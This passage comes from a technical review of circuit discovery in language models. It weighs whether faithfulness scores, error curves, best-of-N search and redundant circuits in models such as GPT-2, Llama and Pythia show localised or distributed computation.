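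They also tested how much of the behaviour the score captures. They took sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar, and replaced the nouns with names of people and of things such as places and organisations. The full models still preferred the names of people in 84% to 94% of cases. The circuits did so in only 5% for GPT-2, 17% for Llama, 47% for Gemma and 52% for Qwen. The circuits usually did much better when only the sentences or only the nouns changed. A circuit can recover over 85% of the score on one set of prompts and still lack parts that the model needs for very similar ones.

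### Statistical tests of published circuits

How faithful does a circuit have to be before we should believe in it? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, answered this with a set of statistical tests, three of which describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other about equally often. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
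- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the original model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The tests covered six circuits. Two are synthetic, in small transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Of the remaining two, one performs IOI and the other performs greater-than, the task of completing a span of years.

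| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits in GPT-2, the only ordinary pretrained language model tested, fail every test. But the equivalence test is so strict that a circuit recovering 99% of the model's score on every prompt would fail it, because the circuit would never outperform the model. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss one.

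The failures on minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and half of those from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested whole heads and could remove other heads first. An edge with a backup looks unnecessary while the backup is in place, but it matters in their test once the backup is removed.

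Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. That sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it is partly a matter of size. If a task needs all 963 edges of the IOI circuit, and we keep each edge of the model with a probability of 90%, the chance of keeping all 963 is

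$$0.9^{963} \approx 10^{-44}$$

For the 24 edges of the docstring circuit, the same chance is about 8%. Random sets can therefore fail because they lack a few essential edges, no matter how much useful information their other edges carry. Outperforming random sets shows that it matters which edges we keep, but not that the circuit is small.

In the removal tests, removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing random sets of the same size from the rest of the model. For all but the docstring circuit, it also did more damage than removing random sets drawn from the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, however, replacing the circuit's edge values with values from a corrupted prompt did more damage than doing the same to every edge in the model. This did not happen when the values were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage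 from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

### From "sufficient" to "used"

The weakest premise is that the intact model uses any set of components that is sufficient in isolation. This can fail when a model has backup components, as in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A circuit with the backups in place of the name movers might therefore be sufficient, even though the backups do not normally do the copying. Drawing an error curve means ablating most of the model, which could cause many such substitutions.

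Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the problem in terms of causal inference. An ablation supports a claim about its average effect on the output for the prompts tested. It does not establish that the circuit is the mechanism behind the behaviour, because other explanations may fit the same result. Establishing that requires either further interventions that rule out the alternatives or an argument that there are none.

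Geng and colleagues tested a related worry, which they call context distortion: that ablating the components around a circuit changes how the circuit itself behaves. They took published circuits, replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit, and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence also agreed more often with the model's answers on new prompts.

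The divergence usually ranked the better of two altered circuits higher. On IOI, with values from other prompts on the ablated edges, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 6.1% of pairs, and that circuit agreed with the model 2.75 percentage points less often on average. With average values on the ablated edges, the error rate rose to 24.7%. For circuits that four automatic methods found on IOI and three other tasks, the rate was between 13.2% and 24.4% with values from other prompts. Geng and colleagues selected 100 wrong rankings and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the intact model's signals, so the changes to those signals probably contributed to the errors.

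These results cast more doubt on small differences in faithfulness than on large ones. Geng and colleagues also measured agreement with the model's answers with the rest of the model ablated, so neither of their two measures directly shows what the intact model uses.

Defenders of the argument can reply that sufficiency need not be the only test. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a search program to find circuits, acknowledges that a faithful circuit may be an artefact of the search and proposes three checks. The circuit should contain the parts already identified by hand, the behaviour should collapse without it, and a random set of the same size should fail to reproduce the behaviour. Removing any large part of a model is likely to harm it, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the removal test fairer by subtracting the damage caused by removing a control set of matched capacity.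 Wu and Barez, who look for circuits behind answers to single questions, found that the components outside their circuits scored about as badly as random sets.

This reply is partly convincing. In a removal test the rest of the model still works normally, so context distortion is less of a concern. If the behaviour fails when we corrupt 20 connections but survives when we corrupt any of a hundred other groups of 20, it is hard to argue that the model does not use the first 20.

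The removal test and the curve may support claims about different sets of edges. In GPT-2's animacy circuit, removal shows that the top 20 edges matter as a group, but the curve reaches its threshold only at 1,342 edges. Any circuit that contains those 20 will pass the removal test, whatever else it contains, so passing is no evidence that the model uses the other 1,322.

Removing one component at a time can also miss components that the model uses, such as the redundant copies in the toy models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that restoring a single copy in a corrupted run reveals its role. When components only work together, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one reveals its role. A thorough experiment should therefore both restore and corrupt components.

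Researchers can also test a proposed mechanism without ablating anything. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The intact model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. This supports the view that the model relies on detecting duplicates, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. The result is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the list of heads, because a different set of heads that detected duplicates would make the same mistake.

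## The case that a slow curve shows distributed information

When an error curve falls slowly, researchers often conclude that the prediction depends on information spread over a large share of the model's edges. The ranking puts the most useful edges first, so if those recover little, no other set of the same size should do better.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, made this argument about two language models that accept speech and text, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. The models answered questions about short statements, such as how many times someone had been married. Cho and colleagues ranked attention heads and single MLP neurons with a version of EAP-IG, once for written statements and once for spoken ones. They kept the smallest share of components that gave faithfulness above 0.8, which was 20% in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. At equal sizes, the audio circuits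 were generally less faithful than the text circuits. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that audio processing is more distributed and needs a larger share of the components.

The comparison keeps the budget equal, but the ranking may not be equally good for both kinds of input. If EAP-IG's estimates are less accurate for audio, the audio circuits will score lower at every size even if the two computations are equally concentrated.

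Uddin, Alam and Pasha make a similar inference from circuit size in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026). In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, their circuit for modular arithmetic had 198 nodes and kept 87% of the model's accuracy, while their circuit for a test of common-sense reasoning had 734 nodes and kept only 74%. They attribute the larger circuits to "the distributed nature of linguistic computation". However, their search covers only MLP features, not attention heads. If common-sense reasoning relies more on attention than arithmetic does, the search will return a large circuit that performs badly, even if the computation it misses takes place in only a few heads.

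### When the ranking can be trusted

In an additive model the inference from a slow curve is valid. Let c_i be the share of the task score that component i contributes, and let c_(1), c_(2) and so on be the same shares sorted from largest to smallest. Then for every set C of k components

$$F(C) = \sum_{i \in C} c_i \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{(j)}$$

so the top k components are the best possible choice, and if they miss the target, every other set of that size misses it too. This holds only if the scores are exact and the ranking uses their signs, which the usual ranking does not.

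Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) prove in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG can rank edges in the wrong order even in an additive model. It gives every blended prompt equal weight in its average, but an edge's value may change much more between some blends than between others.

For example, let t be the clean prompt's share of the blend, running from 0 to 1. Edge A adds 0.6t to the task score. Edge B carries the value y = t² and adds y − y²/2. Over the whole range A adds 0.6 and B adds 0.5. EAP-IG scores A correctly, but gives B

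$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 (1 - t^2)\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and ranks it above A. Wu and colleagues' own method, CEAP, weights each sensitivity by how much the edge's value changes at that blend, which gives B the correct 0.5. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's from one sample of prompts to the next, but only about equally faithful. This flaw is therefore probably not the main reason for slow curves.

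Interactions between edges are a bigger problem, because even exact scores for single edges miss them. Suppose a prediction depends on two routes through the model, each made of two edges in a row and supplying half of the task score. Corrupting any one edge cuts its route and halves the task score, so all four edges tie. A circuit limited to two edges recovers half the task score if both edges lie on the same route, and nothing otherwise. Only two of the six possible pairs share a route, and the single-edge scores don't distinguish them from the other four. Tiny errors in those scores will decide the order, and two times out of three the top pair will recover nothing.

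### Best-of-N search

Wu and Barez got a slow curve and tested whether the search caused it. They searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the circuit behind its answer to a single question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Their corrupted prompt kept the four options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The task score was the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the wrong ones, and they measured recovery as 1 minus the capped error |1 − F|.

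On 152 astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the total, before its circuits beat random sets of the same size. Averaging over more blended prompts did not help. Wu and Barez suggest that the answers may need that many edges, or that EAP-IG may be unable to find the right ones. Its failure to beat random sets at smaller sizes can't show which explanation is right, because no ranking could beat a random choice if every edge contributed equally.

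They had noticed that EAP-IG could fail on a prompt and succeed on its paraphrases. The edges it chose for a paraphrase sometimes recovered the answer to the original prompt, when the edges it chose for the original did not. Their best-of-N search makes use of this:

1. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores every edge separately for the original and for each paraphrase, which gives ten rankings.
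3. The top k edges of each ranking form a candidate circuit, so there are ten candidates.
4. The model runs on the original question with each candidate in turn, and the experimenter keeps the most faithful one.

The experimenter repeats the last two steps for every edge budget.

With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, the best-of-N circuits had an average faithfulness of about 0.6 on MMLU questions. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach the same level. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 1.6 million edges, best-of-N reached a faithfulness of 0.4 with 5,000 edges, while plain EAP-IG did not reach that level with 300,000.

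These results rule out an even spread, in which 5,000 edges would recover only 1.3% of the score. They also suggest the improvement comes from trying several combinations. When Wu and Barez averaged the scores from all ten versions into one ranking, that ranking did no better than the one from the original question alone.

The two-route example shows why several tries can help so much. If small errors pick one of the six pairs at random each time, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is

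$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.98$$

But the method would usually fail on a slightly larger example. With ten routes of ten edges each, a budget of 50 edges can cover five complete routes and could recover half the score. Fifty edges chosen at random have only a 0.06% chance of containing any given route, so ten tries would usually recover nothing. A failed best-of-N search is therefore weak evidence that the information is spread out.

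Wu and Barez's removal test also suggests that edges interact. The complements scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, even when the circuit came from plain EAP-IG and was unfaithful. If the edges' effects were additive, the scores of a circuit and its complement would add up to 1. Capped scores don't add exactly, but such a large shortfall suggests that edges inside and outside the circuit depend on each other. The removal test is also poor evidence for the winning circuits, since the unfaithful circuits passed it too.

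### The missing 40%, and the role of luck

An average of 0.6 can arise in several ways. The circuits might recover about 60% of the score on every question, or nearly all of it on some and very little on others. A circuit that overshoots to 1.4 times the model's score also gets 0.6. Random sets already score 0.1 to 0.2, so the improvement over chance is smaller than 0.6.

Wu and Barez conclude that the slow curve was due to EAP-IG and not to the model. Their evidence supports this up to a faithfulness of about 0.6, but we can't tell from it how many edges 0.9 would take. Recovering the rest could take many edges, as it did for Elimadi on IOI. An MMLU answer might then have a compact core and a remainder spread over much of the model.

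Best-of-N may also reward luck, because it picks the candidate with the highest faithfulness score on a question and then reports that same score. If ten equally good candidates had independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected average would be 0.5, but the expected best score would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

Circuits are usually compared with random sets of edges, and each of the 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues tested beat 100 such sets. But best-of-N takes the best of ten tries, so a fair control must also get ten. Wu and Barez ran this control, and the best of ten random sets stayed near 0.2 until the budget exceeded 50,000 edges. A lucky choice of random edges therefore can't explain a score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges.

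But the best of ten reasonable candidates may still have scored well partly by luck, since their scores could vary more than those of random sets. Wu and Barez also generated candidates without paraphrases, by adding random noise to the original edge scores or by replacing 10% or 30% of the chosen edges at random. These methods also showed promise for finding small, faithful circuits for the astronomy questions, although paraphrases worked better, so at least some of the improvement probably comes from selection alone.

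In a separate experiment, Wu and Barez tested the winning circuits on a measure other than the score used to select them. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured "he" or "she" in line with a stereotype, and found ten circuits for each prompt. They then looked for gender-related features in the best and worst circuits using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a component's output into features that are easier to interpret. Setting those features to zero reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. We would not expect this difference if luck alone had separated the best circuits from the worst.

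A lucky set of 5,000 edges still reproduces the answer to that question, so luck does not undermine the claim about size. But it leaves uncertain whether the intact model uses that set and whether the set would work on any other question.

Differences between prompts can also slow a curve. Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject–verb agreement templates whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. If ten templates each depended on their own 100 edges, with no overlap, a circuit for all of them would need 1,000. The curve for the mixed prompts would look much more spread out than the curve for any single template.

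### Evidence from the size of each head's contribution

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model spreads part of a computation over many components. Gao and Gao studied how a model learns invented labels from examples in its prompt. A typical prompt lists twelve sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" for a pleasant experience or "bar" for an unpleasant one, and ends with a new, unlabeled sentence. The score is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. Gao and Gao measure it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a margin of 1.3 nats means that the model gives the right label 3.7 times the probability of the other.

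In Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 attention heads, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the vector of its label. About ninety "reader" heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes and copy the matching labels. Two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label.

Gao and Gao's final circuit has 189 heads. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the last position of the prompt with those heads' outputs on a different prompt that used the same two labels. They left all earlier positions unchanged, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them. With only the 189 heads running normally at the last position, the margin was more than double the intact model's, because the other heads on balance reduce it. Measured as |1 − F|, this overshoot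 would be a larger error than the one from removing every head.

The size of this circuit is no better as evidence of spread than the size of any other. A smaller set of 79 heads had already kept about 60% of the margin, and other sets might do better. The stronger evidence comes from measuring how much each head contributes in the intact model. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the margin can be split exactly:

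$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w^\top e + \sum_i w^\top a_i + \sum_l w^\top m_l\Big)$$

Here e is the token embedding, a_i is the output of head i, and m_l is the output of the MLP in layer l. The vector w is the direction that favours the right label over the other, and ρ is the overall size of the residual stream, which the model divides by before computing the logits. On average, this sum was within 0.045 nats of the model's actual margin.

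No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. If the heads supply a margin M and none of them contributes more than β, the number of heads n must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{M}{\beta} = \frac{1.3}{0.2} = 6.5$$

so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. This argument requires no edge ranking, because any six heads supply at most 1.2 nats, no matter how we choose them.

Seven heads are only 0.6% of the model's total, though, and the minimum is even lower for the quantity Gao and Gao measured. The average margin on these prompts was 0.68 nats, and 1.3 nats is the change in the margin when they replaced the new sentence with one of the other class. A head can account for 0.4 nats of that change by going from +0.2 to −0.2, so the minimum is four heads, as Gao and Gao point out.

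The measured contributions are more informative than the bound. Fourteen heads supply half of the change, and 46 supply 80%. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another developer, eight heads supply half and 45 supply 80%. These counts depend on ranking the heads, but direct contributions add up, so the ranking is as reliable as in the additive model.

A direct contribution is credited to the last component that writes it, so the spread describes only the final step. Earlier steps are more concentrated. Two heads that compute the class of the new sentence account for 40% of the change in the margin. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, three of the 72 groups of heads in the reader layers accounted for about half of the effect.

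It is also unclear whether the model spreads information or only output strength. Even a single reader head attends more to labels of the matching class, so it has some information about the answer. Gao and Gao therefore suggest that the model uses many readers because each one's output is too weak. A 3.4-million-parameter transformer they trained on a simplified version of the task supports this explanation, since it needed only one or two readers, whose outputs were strong enough on their own.

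Gao and Gao tested this explanation in Qwen and got a mixed result. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, depending on the labels. But when they removed the other seventeen of the twenty strongest readers, the margin stayed about 0.45 nats below normal even after they multiplied the output of those three by four. They conclude that the other heads carry information the three lack, and they leave open why training spread the computation this way.

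They also predicted that removing the seven largest direct contributors would reduce the average margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero. Contributions measured in the intact model may poorly predict the effect of removing heads, because the remaining heads can change their output. For the same reason, the bound of 0.2 nats per head applies only to the intact model. A head might contribute more once others are removed, so the bound does not strictly limit how small a sufficient circuit can be.

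### Upper and lower bounds

Any circuit that reaches a given faithfulness puts an upper bound on the size of the smallest such circuit. To prove that the smallest has more than k edges, we would have to show that every set of k edges fails. GPT-2 small has about 3.6 × 10³⁸ sets of ten edges. An ordinary error curve tests one set at each budget, and best-of-N tests ten, so a slow curve gives no lower bound. Testing every subset is feasible only in very small models. Wu and Barez note that fully accounting for interactions between edges is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

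Searching backwards from the full model can still overstate how many components a prediction needs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output 1 when the inputs differ, and one always outputs 0. The model combines them by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of the components output 1. The matching pairs cancel, so the model outputs x₂, which the first component could produce alone. A search that removes one component at a time can drop the one that always outputs 0, but it then stops at five because removing any of those changes the model's output.

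A lower bound requires a proof that covers the untested sets. Hadad and colleagues show how such a proof can work, using what they call blocking subgraphs. If removing a group of components makes the full model fail, and adding components never makes a working circuit fail, then every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. If we find thirty such groups with no members in common, every working circuit must have at least thirty components.

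In the toy model with 1,000 equal components, removing any 101 leaves 89.9% of the margin. A circuit that has to recover 90% can therefore omit at most 100 components and needs at least 900, so in this model the slow curve correctly indicates that the prediction is spread across many components.

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on vision models. The obstacle to extending their work to language models is the condition that adding components never makes a working circuit fail. This condition does not hold in general, since Elimadi's curves include dips where adding edges lowers faithfulness. Without it, even a removal test as clear as the one on animacy gives no lower bound, because a smaller circuit might work without any of the top 20 connections even though the full model fails without them.

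## When several different circuits support the same prediction

Redundancy can make both readings of the error curve true at once. In the copies model, any one of ten components supplies the whole margin. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has one component, so the curve can be steep, but the model can still make the prediction after losing any nine of the ten. Whether we call such a prediction localised depends on whether we count the components that are enough to produce it or those we would have to remove to stop it.

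A trained model can be redundant because some components stay inactive until others fail, or because several routes to the answer always run in parallel.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup heads in the IOI circuit stay idle until the name movers stop, and only then begin copying the right name. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described a more general version of this behavior, which they named the hydra effect. Chen and colleagues recount that when an experimenter ablates an important attention head or layer, another component takes over. Researchers also call this self-repair.

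Self-repair can distort an edge ranking just as the copies do, even when the other components only partly replace what was removed. Suppose a head adds 2 logits to the margin, and the other components raise their combined contribution by 1.9 when it is removed. Removing the head then lowers the margin by only 0.1 logits, so the head ranks near the bottom and is added to the circuit late, which makes the curve rise more slowly.

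Makou and colleagues cite an example of the other kind of redundancy. Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model, while it reasoned step by step. They found several pathways writing the answer token at the same time, each collecting it from a different part of the text, such as the question or the model's own reasoning.

We can't tell idle backups from parallel routes using the error curve, because either can produce the prediction once all other components are removed. To tell them apart, we have to look at the intact model, where parallel routes contribute to the prediction but idle backups contribute little.

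One behaviour can also have several circuits even when the search for them is not flawed. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate circuit, which is possible only at that size. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux's group found multiple circuits that made no errors, and the number of valid explanations rose dramatically with network size.

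### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that GPT-2 small contains many different circuits for the same task and that, unlike backups, these circuits are active in normal operation.

To find them, they modified DiscoGP, a search method that learns which edges to keep instead of ranking them. Every edge e has an adjustable number l_e, which the function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the edge. After a first search has produced a circuit R, a second search adds a penalty for reusing its edges:

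$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model. The search minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and three other terms, which favour circuits that perform the task, small circuits, and circuits whose complement fails.

Unlike most of the experiments described so far, these set ablated edges to zero instead of using values from a corrupted prompt. They also score circuits by accuracy, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

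This search produced the two IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges described earlier, which share 96 edges. That is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the same components. Each involves about 70% of the model's nodes, and they share 64% of their combined nodes, compared with about 54% for random choices.

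Some of the difference between circuits appears even without the penalty. Two ordinary searches from different random starting points gave circuits of 897 and 971 edges. They shared 292 edges, or 18.5% of their combined edges. On eight other tasks, pairs found with the penalty shared between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches for IOI circuits, with and without the penalty.

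| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy of the circuit | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Average accuracy of the complement | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| Edges found in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges found in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

Each circuit has about 3% of the model's edges, but the 20 circuits found with the penalty together cover 23%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, because very few edges appear in all of the circuits.

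That conclusion is too strong, because an edge has to appear in every circuit to count as shared. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and would cover about 14,300 edges in total. The real circuits cover about half as many, so the searches often select the same edges, even with a penalty for doing so.

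### Why removing one circuit breaks the model

Circuit A has 1,158 edges and circuit B has 1,289. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's edges in the model, but accuracy falls to 46%. If B could produce the answer independently of A, we would expect the model to keep working.

The result has at least two explanations. The 96 shared edges may provide most of the support for the right name, so that removing A also disables B. Or, as in the push-and-pull model, A and B may be separate circuits that must act together in the intact model to outweigh edges that favour the wrong name. Both explanations can produce exactly the same results, even in a simple additive model. The invented numbers below show logits in favour of the right name.

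| | Common core | Two separate circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the 96 shared edges | 4 | 0 |
| Contribution of A's other 1,062 edges | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution of B's other 1,193 edges | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution of all remaining edges | −1 | −5 |
| **A alone** | 5 | 5 |
| **B alone** | 5 | 5 |
| **Intact model** | 5 | 5 |
| **Model without A** | 0 | 0 |
| **The 96 shared edges alone** | 4 | 0 |
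| **Model without A's other 1,062 edges** | 4 | 0 |

Both explanations fit what Chen and colleagues observed, which is that the two circuits and the intact model choose the right name, while the model without A performs at chance. The last two rows show experiments that would separate the explanations. The common core is the better account if the 96 shared edges can produce the right name on their own, or if the model still chooses it after everything in A except those edges is removed.

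A third possibility, which an additive model leaves out, is that B works as a circuit when all other edges carry zeros but plays no such role in the intact model. DiscoGP chose B's edges because they give the right answer with the other edges zeroed. In that state, the components receive inputs that they may never receive in normal use, and they may respond differently.

The search also partly explains why the complement fails, because it rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model. The failure shows that the model depends on something in A, but that could be a few edges, as it could in the removal test on animacy.

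Scoring circuits by accuracy makes it easier to find more than one for the same prediction. In the pair model, either component alone contributes 5 of the 10 logits, which would be enough to get every prompt right. Two circuits with perfect accuracy can therefore each contain half of a single mechanism.

### The three-edge circuit

Further experiments by Chen and colleagues support the idea of a common core. They narrowed the edges to those shared by more and more of their circuits, testing each set alone. The final set of 11 edges was still over 90% accurate. An exhaustive search within those 11 found a three-edge circuit that chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts.

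The three edges form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output. Removing these edges from the circuits found with the penalty lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%.

It is surprising that this head can do the task, because Wang and colleagues list it as one of the two heads that lower the right answer's score. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and makes that name less likely. The small circuit's wiring suggests how the head might help there. None of the three edges leads to its queries or keys, so it can't favour one token over another and attends to all of them equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so if the head still lowers the scores of the names it attends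 to, it lowers "John" about twice as much, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

This is a guess from the wiring, which Chen and colleagues do not report. If it is right, the three-edge circuit gets the answer by counting names, and a head that opposes the right answer in the intact model supports it in the circuit. The circuit would then be sufficient to produce the answer without being the mechanism the model uses.

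Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take the second row as evidence that no single edge is essential. That is true of the full model, but the three-edge circuit would have no path from input to output if any of its edges were cut. The result for the first edge is unexpected, since Hanna et al. and Punzo et al. found the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP essential on other tasks.

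The sudden fall after a second removal is harder to explain. One cut is enough to stop a chain, so a second should add little. Any routes that can replace the chain after one cut should still be able to replace it after two. The damage must therefore come from other effects of these edges, which the experiment does not identify. The damaged model also ranks the wrong name above the right one on more than two thirds of the prompts. Guessing would do so on only half, so the model has not simply lost the information.

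Chen and colleagues split the IOI prompts by the order of the names to show that the task does not depend on the three edges as a group. The right answer is the name mentioned first in half of the prompts, as in the example about Mary and John, and the name mentioned second in the other half. For each half separately, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges and had less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

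But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier. If the answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name, without checking which name appears twice. These circuits may solve a simpler problem, so they are weak evidence that a circuit can perform IOI itself without the three edges.

### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that every edge e adds a fixed amount J_e(x) to the logits for prompt x, so that the effect of a circuit C is the sum over its edges:

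$$S_C(x) = \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x)$$

A model with E edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of s edges each. Now round every logit to a grid with spacing δ. If no edge adds more than B to any logit, the number of possible rounded results is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where D is the number of logits multiplied by the number of prompts. If there are more circuits than rounded results, at least two circuits must give the same result and therefore differ by at most δ in every logit. If there are enough additional circuits, two that match must also have few edges in common.

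Suppose the full model's top logit exceeds every other logit by at least γ on every prompt. Any circuit whose logits all differ from the model's by less than γ/2 will give the same answer, because the top logit can fall by less than γ/2 and any other logit can rise by less than γ/2.

The argument assumes that edges add up linearly, and it omits the model's normalisation layers. More seriously, two circuits can match each other without matching the model. In the even spread, any two non-overlapping sets of 500 components each give 5 logits, which is only half of the margin. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the circuits' logits are close to the full model's. Its formal statement also assumes that a matching pair with little overlap exists, so it shows what would follow from this kind of redundancy but does not show that GPT-2 has it.

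The counting step also weakens as prompts are added, because D grows with each one. The proof counts one edge per attention head and one per MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and about 10⁴⁷ possible subsets. Suppose we record only the logit difference on each prompt and round it to one of ten values. With 47 prompts there are more possible results than subsets, so counting no longer guarantees that two subsets match. The usual graph of 32,491 edges has about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of 1,000 edges, enough to guarantee a match on about 1,900 prompts with the same rounding. But many of those edges feed into one another, which makes it less plausible that their effects add up.

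### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Makou and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of variety, arguing that circuits can look different even when the computation behind them is the same. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers.

The main task is to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and the model should then predict the target. The task is the same in all five conditions, but the words differ in how often they occur in the model's training data. Four conditions each use words from a single frequency band, and a control condition mixes the bands.

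The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on five models from Pythia, an open family built for research. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of their combined edges that appears in both. To test whether the differences between circuits matter, they started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised for their own band, they should help less on the other bands.

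| Model size (parameters) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable. But the edges found for one band help almost as much on the others, raising the largest model's accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 elsewhere. Most of the variation in structure also appears when the search is repeated within one band, where only 21% to 27% of the largest model's edges are in all three circuits.

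These results help interpret the 11 edges that Chen and colleagues found in every circuit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three recover nearly all of it. If a model has two equally good connections for one step, different searches may find different ones, and then neither will appear in every circuit. The circuits may therefore share a large mechanism even when few edges appear in all of them.

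The results were similar on subject–verb agreement. Edges found for one band gave 94% to 99% as much benefit on other bands as on the original band. But the larger circuits for rare words did not reappear, so they may be specific to the copying task.

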